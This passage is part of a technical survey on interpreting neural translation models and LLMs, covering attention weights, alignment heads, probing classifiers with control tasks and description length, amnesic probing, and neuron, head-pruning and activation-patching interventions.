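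The other settings help to test the premises separately. When all the weights were set to zero, only commas were preserved, so even function words needed something from the source, though often not a particular distribution of weights. The encoder's last state was a poor substitute for the whole sentence, which suggests that information stayed spread across the positions. This mildly supports reading each vector as representing its own word, but doesn't rule out mixing between neighbours.

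### Does an alternative disprove an explanation?

Jain and Wallace introduced the shuffling test in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), working mainly on text classification. They found that very different weights could often give nearly the same prediction, and that attention agreed only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance. They concluded that attention weights do not, in general, explain predictions.

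Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that an explanation can be good without being the only one. They also objected to changing the weights separately for each prediction, because a network learns its attention together with its other parameters and may never produce the weights that a researcher substitutes. They considered it fairer to train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention.

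Both objections apply to the experiment on "accessible", where the researchers chose the alternative weights by hand. But unlike classification, translation has a target prefix, which can make attention irrelevant to a choice. If "united" is enough to predict "states", many attention patterns will yield "states", and none of them explains it. A map of source words then fails because it leaves out the French or English prefix that mostly determined the choice, not because a second source word would explain it equally well.

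In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Moradi and colleagues turned their earlier perturbations into a measure of faithfulness. A model scores well if perturbing the attention weights that should matter changes its predictions. They then added a training objective that rewards this behaviour, which raised the faithfulness score without reducing translation quality. This makes attention maps more trustworthy for models trained with the objective, but it doesn't make an existing system's maps more faithful.

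### What a weight multiplies

The premise that a high weight means much information has a simpler problem. Attention multiplies each weight by a vector, and the vector may be very short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head as:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and f(xⱼ) is the vector at position j after the head has applied its learned value and output transformations. Kobayashi and colleagues measure a position's contribution as ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, the length of the weighted vector. Suppose the end-of-sentence marker has a weight of 0.70 and a vector of length 0.1, while "place" has a weight of 0.20 and a vector of length 4.5. The marker then contributes 0.07 and "place" contributes 0.90, although an attention map would show the marker as far more important.

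They found real cases of this in BERT, an encoder-only language model that often gives high weights to a token separating two passages. The heads that gave this token higher weights tended to transform it into shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so giving it a high weight could be a way for a head to collect almost no information.

They then used the method on a German–English Transformer, training it five times and averaging the results. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the longest weighted vector instead of the highest attention weight reduced the AER from 47.7% to 41.4%. Both figures are for aligning source words with the word that the decoder was about to write.

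Matching attention with the word the decoder had just written, rather than the next word, gave better alignments. When the latest word was "a" and the next would be "student", early layers attended to "ein" and later layers to "Schüler". With the latest word, the alignment error rate was 29.8% from weights alone and 25.0% when vector lengths were included, compared with 28.4% for fast_align and 21.0% for GIZA++.

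In the layer where cross-attention contributed most, the alignment error rate (AER) was 25.0% for the word just written and 83.0% for the next one. The 25.0% is impressive as an alignment score but does little to explain the next word. As Ferrando and Costa-jussà note, such a score shows how closely the decoder's vector for a known target word matches the encoder's vectors.

*Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention* (2019) reports that the heads of a Transformer often point to different source words, each a likely candidate to be translated next. A head can therefore give a high weight to a word that the system could have translated at that step but didn't.

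Vector length is still an incomplete measure of influence because it ignores direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a single long vector might raise the score of "endroit" rather than "lieu". Measuring length corrects the estimate of how much a head takes from each position, but it does not show what later layers do with that information.

Some differences between weights can't affect a head's output at all. If "taken" and "place" happened to have identical value vectors, their weights could be 0.2 and 0.7 or the reverse, and the sum would be the same. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, remove this ineffective part from the attention matrix A. Building on earlier work, they split A into a part A∥ that the value matrix V cancels and a remainder A⊥, so that:

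AV = (A∥ + A⊥)V = A⊥V

In BERT, looking only at the effective part A⊥ made the separator and punctuation less prominent, and nouns and verbs more prominent. The cancelled part is guaranteed to exist only if the input has more positions than a value vector has dimensions, so the method may change little for a short sentence. Where the cancelled part exists, different weights can produce the same result, which weakens any inference from those weights about why the decoder produced its output.

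### Attention to the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that a large class of alignment errors had a use. They trained a German–English Transformer with six layers of four heads each, and aligned every target token with the source token that had the highest average attention weight. Many target tokens aligned with the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop. In the layer that best aligned the word about to be written, links to these two tokens made up 60.6% of alignment errors.

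In every head, the value vector for the end marker had a length close to zero, which suggests an explanation. The decoder adds the result of cross-attention to a vector that already represents the target prefix, so a high weight on the marker adds almost nothing from the source, and the prefix dominates. In one of the five training runs, the network used the full stop for this purpose instead.

To check this interpretation, they measured the contributions of source and prefix separately. They added a little random noise to the source embeddings, kept the prefix intact, and computed the variance of the output token's probability over many runs. Then they added noise to the prefix and kept the source intact. A large variance under source noise means the token depends strongly on the source.

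In one sentence, the system had to write "ladies and gentlemen". The target prefix contributed heavily to "gentlemen", and a gradient-based score singled out "ladies". Cross-attention for "gentlemen" gave much of its weight to the final source tokens. The word "for" depended similarly on the earlier "thanking". By contrast, the first piece of the rare surname "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source, as expected for a name.

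Across the test set, more than half of the attention went to a final token for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 12.4% of verbs. This fits the LSTM result that function words depend less on particular source words, but the two results don't match for every word class. The LSTM still produced 82% of the occurrences of "the" and 88% of those of "is" when the weights were contradictory. In the Transformer, most of the attention went to the final tokens for only 9.4% of determiners and 4.5% of auxiliaries. Evidently, words that are insensitive to the weights don't always ignore the source.

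Ferrando and Costa-jussà also extracted alignments after setting the weights on the final tokens to zero. The alignment error rate (AER) fell from 47.7% to 39.3% for the next word, and from 29.8% to 23.5% for the previous one. So even when a final token had the highest weight, the smaller weights often pointed to a relevant source word.

The researchers conclude that attention weights fail as alignments but largely explain the model's predictions. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the weights and the vector lengths together indicate how much the decoder takes from the source, and so account for mistakes that would otherwise look arbitrary. The weights don't show which part of the prefix mattered; the researchers needed gradients for that. The link between the marker and reliance on the prefix is also only a correlation, because they didn't force the decoder to attend elsewhere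 and check how the prediction changed.

A reader with only the raw map would still be misled, because the map would appear to trace "for" to a full stop. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) similarly summarises the literature as finding that attention correlates with word alignment but does not reproduce it, and that attention also reflects the balance between source and prefix.

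### Alignment heads in language models

In a decoder-only LLM, each head's weights cover the whole prompt and the translation so far, so averaging all the heads can hide any alignment. *Salute the Classic* (2024) shows the weights averaged over the 32 layers of an LLM fine-tuned for translation. When the model translated "Heute gehe ich in den Park" into English, nearly every output token attended most to the same German token, "in".

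The paper relates the pattern to earlier evidence that LLMs gather information from many tokens into one, which later predictions use. On that account, the vector at "in" no longer stands for the word "in", so the pattern doesn't make that word the reason for the whole translation. Other attention weights may have no effect. *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes layers that appear to put all their attention on the token marking the start of the text, leaving the residual stream unchanged. This resembles the use of the end marker in encoder-decoder systems.

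Individual attention heads are more informative than the average across heads. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) identified heads that map source tokens to target tokens in every LLM they studied. These heads were a small fraction of the total, and largely the same ones were active across language pairs. During pre-training, their number grew rapidly, levelled off and later shrank. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing random other heads had little effect, so the alignment heads contribute to the translation itself.

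Even so, a head's attention weight on a word may not match its effect on the next word predicted. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a head in a 40-layer language model that moves through a text in one language and attends to the matching words in another. On balance the head contributed to the right translation, but it sometimes attended to the matching word without directly raising the score of that word's translation. *Disentangling meaning from language in LLM-based machine translation* (2026) also raises the question of whether the outputs of alignment heads produce useful representations of the translation task.

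Alignment heads have a practical use in simultaneous translation, where a system must start translating before the speaker has finished. In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) built such a system from a speech recogniser and the LLM Gemma-4 E4B. The LLM drafts up to 16 tokens at a time. For each token, the system finds the source word that a few chosen heads attend to most. If that word is too far beyond the part of the transcript treated as available, the system discards the rest of the draft and waits.

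Fuxa and Macháček use eight of the model's 336 heads for each language pair. To choose these heads, they had another LLM, GPT-5-mini, align the words of some parallel text. They then scored each head by how often its highest source weight fell on the aligned token. On separate English–German examples, the eight heads together found the aligned token 90.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for all 336.

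This method relies on an LLM to identify which words correspond. For a related type of head, *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared LLM-made links with a human annotator's corrections and found an F1 score (which balances missed and mistaken links) of only 0.76. But replacing one LLM aligner with another hardly changed which heads were chosen; for Chinese, 48 of the top 50 were the same.

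The attention heads chosen in AlignAtt4LLM put surprisingly little weight on the source. In 78 test examples, on average, 9% of their attention went to source words that the system treated as available and 8% to those it didn't yet treat as available. Another 81% went to other parts of the prompt, including the instruction and the translation so far, and 2% to the current draft. For the words that the system accepted, the share going to unavailable source words fell to 1%.

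A head can thus reliably give the matching word the highest weight in the source while giving the source as a whole only about a sixth of its attention. The system needs only the position of that highest weight, and in the competition runs its developers switched off the optional test of how much weight the source received. We might use the ranking of source words to work out which English word "lieu" corresponds to, but not how much that word mattered compared with the French prefix. We also can't conclude from the 81% that the rest of the prompt had most of the influence, because Fuxa and Macháček didn't measure the lengths of the vectors there.

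The system's success is also weaker evidence for these eight heads than it may seem, because much less precise alignments from all 336 heads supported almost the same translation quality. In an English–German comparison, all 336 heads scored 0.885 for quality, against 0.879 for the chosen eight. Using all of them added about a tenth of a second of delay, not counting the extra computing time.

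## What internal representations encode

Attention weights can indicate where a decoder takes information from, but not what that information is. The vector at "place" might encode the word's identity, its part of speech, its position, or the fact that "taken" comes before it. To find out which properties a vector encodes, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each property from the vector.

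### Training a probe

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, used probes to study what translation systems learn about the grammatical form of words. They first trained two-layer LSTM systems with attention on TED talks and froze the weights. They then ran sentences through the encoder and saved the vector at each word. Finally, they trained a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from its saved vector alone, and tested it on new sentences. If h is the vector and z the tag, their classifier computes:

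p(z | h) = softmax(W₂ max(0, W₁h))

Training adjusts only W₁ and W₂ to make the correct tag more probable. A linear probe is simpler, with a single matrix and no hidden layer.

In "It has always taken place.", the correct tag for "place" is noun, but in "They place bets" it is verb. Before the first encoder layer, both sentences have the same embedding for "place", so no probe can tell the two uses apart. The best it can do is give the word its more frequent tag. After the first layer, the vector can also reflect the neighbouring words. Belinkov and colleagues measured how much this helps in systems that translate into English:

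| Source language | Embeddings | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 91.1% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| French | 92.1% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| Czech | 76.3% | 77.0% | 75.7% |

In German, the first layer removed more than a quarter of the probe's errors. The second layer made the probe slightly worse in all three languages, although adding it improved translation in the Arabic–Hebrew systems the researchers checked. They concluded that lower layers capture word structure better, and suggested that higher layers encode more about meaning. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) again found that lower layers tended to be better for parts of speech, while higher layers were better for semantic tags.

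These accuracies mean little without baselines. The simplest is to guess the most common tag every time. The embeddings are a stricter baseline because they show what a probe can achieve without context. An untrained network with the same design shows what a probe can achieve without learning in the encoder. For an upper limit, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* used a network with the same architecture and data but trained it directly on the tagging task.

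Probe accuracy can also depend on the source of the labels. Belinkov and colleagues took most of their labels from automatic taggers. The probe of the word-based system reached 93.5% accuracy on automatic German tags but 87.7% on a German corpus with human-checked tags. The human-checked corpus was smaller and contained different text, so the source of the labels may account for only part of the difference.

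### What learning to translate adds

Another useful baseline is a network trained on the same sentences for a different purpose. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, trained an English–French system whose encoder reduced each sentence to a vector of 1,000 numbers. They labelled 10,000 further English sentences as active or passive, trained a linear classifier on 9,000 of the vectors and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 92.8% of the time, against 82.8% for always guessing "active". With vectors from a network trained to reproduce the English sentence, accuracy was only 82.7%.

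A network that can reproduce "The window was broken" must have kept the difference between active and passive in some form. The probe therefore failed because this information was hard to extract, even though it was present. Training a network on translation instead made the information easy to extract.

Belinkov and colleagues saw a similar, smaller effect. The probe for German parts of speech scored 93.5% when the system translated into English, 92.7% when it translated into Arabic, and 89.3% when it only reproduced the German. They were surprised that English, which has few word forms, produced better source representations than languages with richer morphology. One explanation they offered was that the systems translating into English were better. The 2018 study found little effect of the target language, especially in higher-quality systems, which supports this explanation.

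Architecture had a much larger effect. When Belinkov and colleagues removed attention from their Arabic–English system, accuracy on the encoder's vectors fell from 89.6% to 74.1%. Accuracy on the English–Arabic decoder's vectors fell only from 86.7% to 85.5%. A finding about what an encoder represents may thus depend on how the decoder uses the encoder's output.

### From layer to layer

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) asked why some properties become easier to extract in higher layers and others harder. They trained the same six-layer Transformer design for three tasks: translating English, predicting the next English word, and filling in masked English words. They used the same English sentences and initial weights each time, so differences between the representations came from the task. The main experiments used 5.8 million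 English–German sentence pairs for training.

They estimated mutual information instead of training a classifier. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped them into 10,000 clusters. If X is the token and C its cluster, the mutual information is I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C), where H measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information is high if the cluster nearly determines the token, and zero if every cluster contains the same mixture of tokens.

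In the model trained to predict the next word, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next one grew. The model trained to predict masked words lost information about the token's identity at first and recovered it in the top two layers. The translation encoder also lost some, but much more slowly, and its vectors changed less with each successive layer. This makes sense because the encoder has to keep the source words available for the decoder rather than predict a word.

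Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, so Voita and colleagues checked the result by examining each vector's nearest neighbours. If a vector for "is" has other vectors for "is" around it, the layer has preserved the word's identity. This check gave nearly the same pattern. The translation encoder also preserved position better than the other two models, and its final layer still visibly ordered occurrences of "it" by their place in the sentence.

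In a further experiment, the researchers stopped the other tokens from attending to one chosen token and measured how much those tokens' vectors changed. Rare words generally had more influence than frequent ones, and their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder. This extreme influence disappeared when the researchers retrained the model with 10% of its input tokens randomly replaced, which suggests that overfitting had caused it. The experiment comes closer than a probe to showing what the network does, but it measures changes in other tokens' vectors, not in the translation.

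These results also make it harder to apply older layer-by-layer findings to LLMs, because an LLM's vector at a source word also has to help predict what follows. If large models behave like the small next-word model, their later layers will hold less information about the current source word than a translation encoder's later layers do.

### Decodable but unused

Even if a probe recovers grammatical number from an encoder's vectors almost perfectly, the system may not use number when it chooses between "Elle a" and "Elles ont". The probe's accuracy depends only on the vectors and the labels, so it does not show whether the decoder uses that information.

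A probe can predict a property from an encoder's vectors equally well whether or not the decoder uses that property. For example, an encoder might produce vectors with two coordinates, the second of which is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. A probe could then predict the subject's grammatical number perfectly from the second coordinate. One decoder might score French words using both coordinates, and another using only the first. The probe would be equally accurate for both systems, but the second coordinate could change the translation only in the system whose decoder uses it.

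*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that neural networks can encode linguistic properties that their main task doesn't require. One plausible mechanism is that a Transformer's layers add to the residual stream, so information from the input can persist unless something removes it. Voita and colleagues cite earlier work in which untrained LSTMs preserved word identity better than trained ones, and explain that an untrained network hasn't learned to discard information.

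Probing may still indicate what a model uses if training tends to make useful information accessible. Probes distinguished active from passive sentences with 92.8% accuracy when the model was trained to translate and 82.7% when it was not, which is some evidence of this tendency. But the decoder may have used only something correlated with the passive, such as the presence of "was" or "by", rather than the distinction itself.

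The objection doesn't apply to every use of a probe. A probe meant only to detect a problem, such as hallucinations, can rely on information that the model doesn't use.

### Did the probe learn the property itself?

A second weakness of probing is that a powerful classifier, given enough training data, could learn tags for thousands of individual words. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence that the vectors represent parts of speech.

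In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed using a control task to test how well a probe can memorise labels. They assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. For example, "place" might always be tagged as an adverb and "taken" as a number. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

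"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was hardly more accurate on real tags but could memorise far more. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points.

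Selectivity also casts doubt on comparisons between layers. Probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess the tag. The same could be true of the translation encoders in which the first layer gave higher accuracy than the second, particularly since Belinkov and colleagues used a probe with a large hidden layer (typically 500 units). But word identity can't fully explain those results, because the embeddings also contain it and gave lower accuracy than the first layer.

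According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of current methods, low selectivity means only that we can't tell what the probe relied on. It does not show that a property is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method more fundamentally. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags and so looked unselective, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't encode a random task. This assumption fails because the random tags depend on word identity, which representations do encode.

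Control tasks also have to account for any shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies LLMs' step-by-step reasoning, where a probe could succeed just by detecting a vector's position in the reasoning. One of its control tasks shuffles the labels only among vectors at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat this control.

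### Counting the bits

Another remedy is to measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has to send a set of labels to Bob, who already has the vectors. The more clearly the vectors encode the property, the fewer bits she needs. In one version of the method, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far. The total cost is:

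L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. For example, with 100 labels and four possible tags, sending the first ten labels without a probe takes 20 bits. If the probe then gives each of the remaining 90 labels a probability of 0.9, they take about 14 bits, for a total of about 34. With another set of vectors, the probe might give the next 40 labels a probability of only 0.5 and the last 50 a probability of 0.9. The total would then be about 68 bits, although both probes end up equally good.

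On ELMo's embeddings, a standard probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the embeddings encode the random tags better. Description length correctly favoured the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. It was also more stable. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, the first layer's accuracy went from 97.48% to 97.38% and the second layer's from 97.31% to 97.48%, reversing their order. Description length always ranked the first layer ahead. The German difference of 0.1 points between encoder layers is no larger than these fluctuations.

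This ranking conflicts with selectivity, which favours ELMo's second layer. Selectivity measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds what it could achieve by memorising words, while description length measures how easily the probe can learn the real labels, even if word identity helps. *On the Linguistic Representational Power* and similar studies of translation encoders compare accuracies, which don't directly show how the encoders' layers would rank on either measure.

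Both remedies improve the measurement of what the vectors contain, but neither shows whether the decoder uses that information, because the decoder plays no part in the measurement.

### Removing the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted a property from a model's vectors and checked whether the model's predictions changed. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, then projected every vector onto the null space of the probe's weights, which removed the information the probe had used. Another linear probe might still find traces of the property, so they repeated this until no linear probe could predict it better than guessing the most common label.

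In the last layer of BERT, linear probes could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy and the end with 83.1%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Removing the start or end information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3% respectively. But removing information about broad parts of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for prediction, although six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

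The result for phrase boundaries depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict, as it could in that experiment. When the researchers masked the word, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, more than removing random directions did. The model may therefore use a property for one kind of prediction but not for another.

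Deleting only the intended property is difficult. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with the original removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and two more precise ones. Mean projection removes one direction per label, calculated from the average vectors of the labelled groups. LEACE provably removes all linearly available information about the property. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each removal, with its accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions in brackets. Before any removal, accuracy was 94.1%.

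| Method | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so the loss of accuracy in those cases was not evidence that BERT uses the property. The newer methods support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by about 85 points with INLP and only 7 with LEACE.

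A drop in accuracy after a property is precisely removed is good evidence that later computation depends on the deleted information. It doesn't prove that the model uses the labelled property itself, because the removal may also have deleted a correlated feature. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the property, since the model could have used it in an earlier layer or could still use a nonlinear form that the removal missed.

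Translation adds a further complication because the decoder can also read the target prefix. If a researcher deleted grammatical number from the encoder's vectors, the decoder might start with "Elles" instead of "Elle". But if the prefix already contained "Elle", the decoder could still produce the singular verb "a" without information about number from the source. Deleting number could therefore affect one word and not the next, so the researcher would have to measure the effect token by token.

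### A representation shared across languages

Much recent work on LLM representations examines whether models convert different languages into a common form. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye et al., 2026) describes two kinds of earlier evidence. When researchers applied a model's final output step to vectors from its middle layers, English tokens appeared before tokens of the target language, which suggested that the model works in English. Other researchers found grammatical features that several languages share, which suggests a representation that isn't specific to any one language.

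To separate these possibilities, Harrasse and colleagues trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then trained cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the output of a model's feed-forward blocks with a set of features that people can examine more easily than neurons. For each feature f they calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

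H(f) = −Σₗ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is language l's share of the text sequences that activated the feature. When scores are rescaled to a maximum of 1, a feature active only in French scores 0, one split equally between French and German scores about 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1.

The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle ones and fell again towards the output. The pattern held for every mixture of languages and for Llama-3.2-1B, an existing model. It also appeared in a model trained only on the four languages other than English, so a shared space does not have to be based on English. A four-layer model didn't show the pattern.

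These scores don't show that the model uses a feature, since a feature can respond to five languages without affecting the next token. They also don't show that the feature represents meaning, since a feature that responded to commas would also score highly. Reading English tokens from the middle layers requires no new classifier, so it avoids the problem of a probe learning the task itself. But it doesn't show that the model needs those tokens to reach its answer.

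Harrasse and colleagues come closer to showing that models use the shared features. Their attribution graphs trace a predicted token back through the features and keep those with the largest estimated effects on its score. Clusters of multilingual features also appeared in the middle layers of these graphs. The estimates hold attention and other nonlinear steps fixed. The researchers also suppressed one language and substituted another by altering features in the final layers, but those features encode which language to write in, so the experiment does not test the shared features directly. The models were also continuing sentences, such as a list of the seasons, rather than translating them, and a model might rely on shared features more for one task than the other.

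## What changes when neurons, heads or layers are altered

A probe can recover grammatical number from an encoder's vectors even if the decoder never uses it. Altering the vectors supports a stronger claim because it tests whether the decoder uses this information. If a researcher changes the part of a vector that marks a subject as plural, and the French verb changes from "ont" to "a", the translation must have depended on that part.

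The evidence still applies only to the particular change made, and it is weaker if that change puts the network into a state it never reaches on its own.

### Changing the tense with one neuron

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, altered individual neurons in LSTM systems that translated United Nations documents from English into five languages. They first needed to find neurons worth altering, and they wanted to do so without linguistic labels. They reasoned that if separately trained networks develop neurons with similar behaviour, those neurons are probably useful. They therefore scored each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another model:

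MaxCorr(xᵢ) = max |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ)|

Here xᵢ is the neuron's activation across the words of a text, xⱼ is the activation of a neuron in another model, and ρ is the correlation between them. In an English–Spanish system with 500 neurons in its top encoder layer, setting the 50 highest-ranked neurons to zero lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 or 3 points for the 50 lowest-ranked neurons.

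Many of the important neurons mostly tracked the current word's position in the sentence or its identity, and had little to do with grammar. Position accounted for 92% of the variation in the top-ranked neuron.

To control the translation, Bau and colleagues looked for encoder neurons that predicted a property of the matching Spanish word, such as its tense. They set a neuron to a value based on its average activations for past and present verbs, then let the decoder translate as usual. Changing one neuron turned the past into the present in 67% of cases and lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Changing the present into the past worked in 49% of cases. In the French translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the verb changed from "a appuyé" (supported) to "appuie" (supports).

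The best success rates for number and gender were lower, at 37% and 21%, even with five neurons altered. Bau and colleagues suggest that these properties are spread over more neurons than tense is. Spanish grammar may also be responsible, because a verb can change its tense but most nouns have a fixed gender, so the system has to find a different noun. In one case it replaced "las partes" (the parties) with "los partidos", which is masculine but usually means political parties.

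The interventions also used values far outside an LSTM's output range of −1 to 1. The French example used −20 and a Chinese one used −50. The decoder evidently responds to these neurons, but no English sentence could have produced such values. Even with the best setting, 311 of the 1,225 past-tense verbs had no tensed counterpart in the translation.

### Removing most of the attention heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) let the network adjust while they removed parts of it. They studied Transformers that translated from English and had 48 encoder heads, and found that some heads had recognisable roles. Positional heads gave their highest weight to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked grammatically related words more often than a rule based on the usual distance between such words. In one English–Russian model,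 the best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the rule. Another head, in the first layer, tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence.

To find out which heads the model needed, they multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

L = L_translation + λ Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

A larger λ closes more gates, and a head with a closed gate contributes nothing. The gates are random during training but end up almost fully open or closed. The researchers kept the decoder's weights fixed so that the decoder could not take over the functions of the encoder's heads.

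Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. For film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. Heads with recognisable roles tended to be removed last, and a model with 17 heads left still performed every role the researchers had identified.

As the other 38 heads were removed, some of their roles moved to the remaining ones, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. Because the encoder kept training throughout, the experiment shows that a trained network can learn to work with ten encoder heads. The original network may have relied on more.

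Another comparison suggests that the extra heads help during training. When Voita and colleagues pruned heads from all three kinds of attention, leaving 26 of 144, BLEU fell from 29.6 to 28.9. A new network trained from the start with the same 26 heads reached only 28.4. In these experiments, pruning removed encoder heads first and generally kept cross-attention heads longest, as expected, since the decoder has no other route to the source sentence.

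### Copying an activation between runs

Activation patching, the copying of an activation from one run of a model into another, leaves the weights alone and requires no further training. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, measure the effect of a head l as:

Δₗ = log p(y | c̃, a⁽ˡ⁾(c̃) ← ā⁽ˡ⁾(c)) − log p(y | c̃)

Here c is a clean prompt, c̃ is a corrupted one, and y is the correct next token. The arrow means replacing the head's activation on the corrupted prompt, a⁽ˡ⁾(c̃), with its average activation over many clean prompts, ā⁽ˡ⁾(c).

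For example, a clean prompt might pair "green" with "vert" and "red" with "rouge", then end with "yellow", which the model should follow with "jaune". A corrupted prompt pairs "green" with the Spanish "verde" and "red" with the Portuguese "vermelho", so it doesn't indicate that the answer should be in French. In this example, "jaune" has an invented probability of 0.90 after the clean prompt and 0.02 after the corrupted one.

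| Run | Probability of "jaune" | Δ (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 0.02 | – |
| Corrupted prompt, head A patched | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| Corrupted prompt, head B patched | 0.021 | 0.05 |
| Clean prompt | 0.90 | (3.81 above the corrupted prompt) |

Patching head A recovers about 42% of the gap in log-probability between the two runs, so head A probably carries information about the target language. Patching head B recovers almost none of the gap, but head B may still be essential. If it detects the colour yellow, for example, it does so equally well in both runs, so copying its activation from one to the other changes nothing.

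The earlier patch from "It has always taken time." ran in the other direction, so it measured damage rather than recovery. Damage indicates that the behaviour needed the normal activation, while recovery indicates that the normal activation was enough to restore part of the behaviour.

### A few heads for many language pairs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, measured damage to single-word translation, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They typically prompted the model to translate an English word into Chinese. In the altered version of the prompt, they replaced the name of the target language with "Nothing".

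They used path patching, which restricts the routes by which a change can spread. They gave one head its activation from the altered prompt, held all the other heads at their normal activations, and let the change reach the output through the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. If y is the correct word's normal logit and ỹ its logit after patching, the effect is essentially:

δ = (ỹ − y) / y

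A fall in the logit from 20 to 19 would be an effect of −5%. Fewer than 5% of heads changed the logit by more than 1% on average, and these heads were mostly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Language pairs with the same source or the same target shared more than 60% of their important heads. For opposite directions, such as Chinese–English and English–Chinese, the overlap was more than 70%.

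Path patching holds the other heads fixed, so it misses any influence a head has through later heads. Early heads may therefore matter much more than these results suggest.

Zhang and colleagues checked their selection by replacing the outputs of several heads with averages from the altered prompts. Accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced the outputs of the important heads, but stayed within 2% when they chose heads at random. They also fine-tuned only the important heads, which raised German–English BLEU from 24.8 to 37.1, compared with 35.4 for fine-tuning the whole model. Fine-tuning randomly chosen parts of the same size reached 32.5, which means that much of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right heads.

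### Choosing the language and matching the meaning

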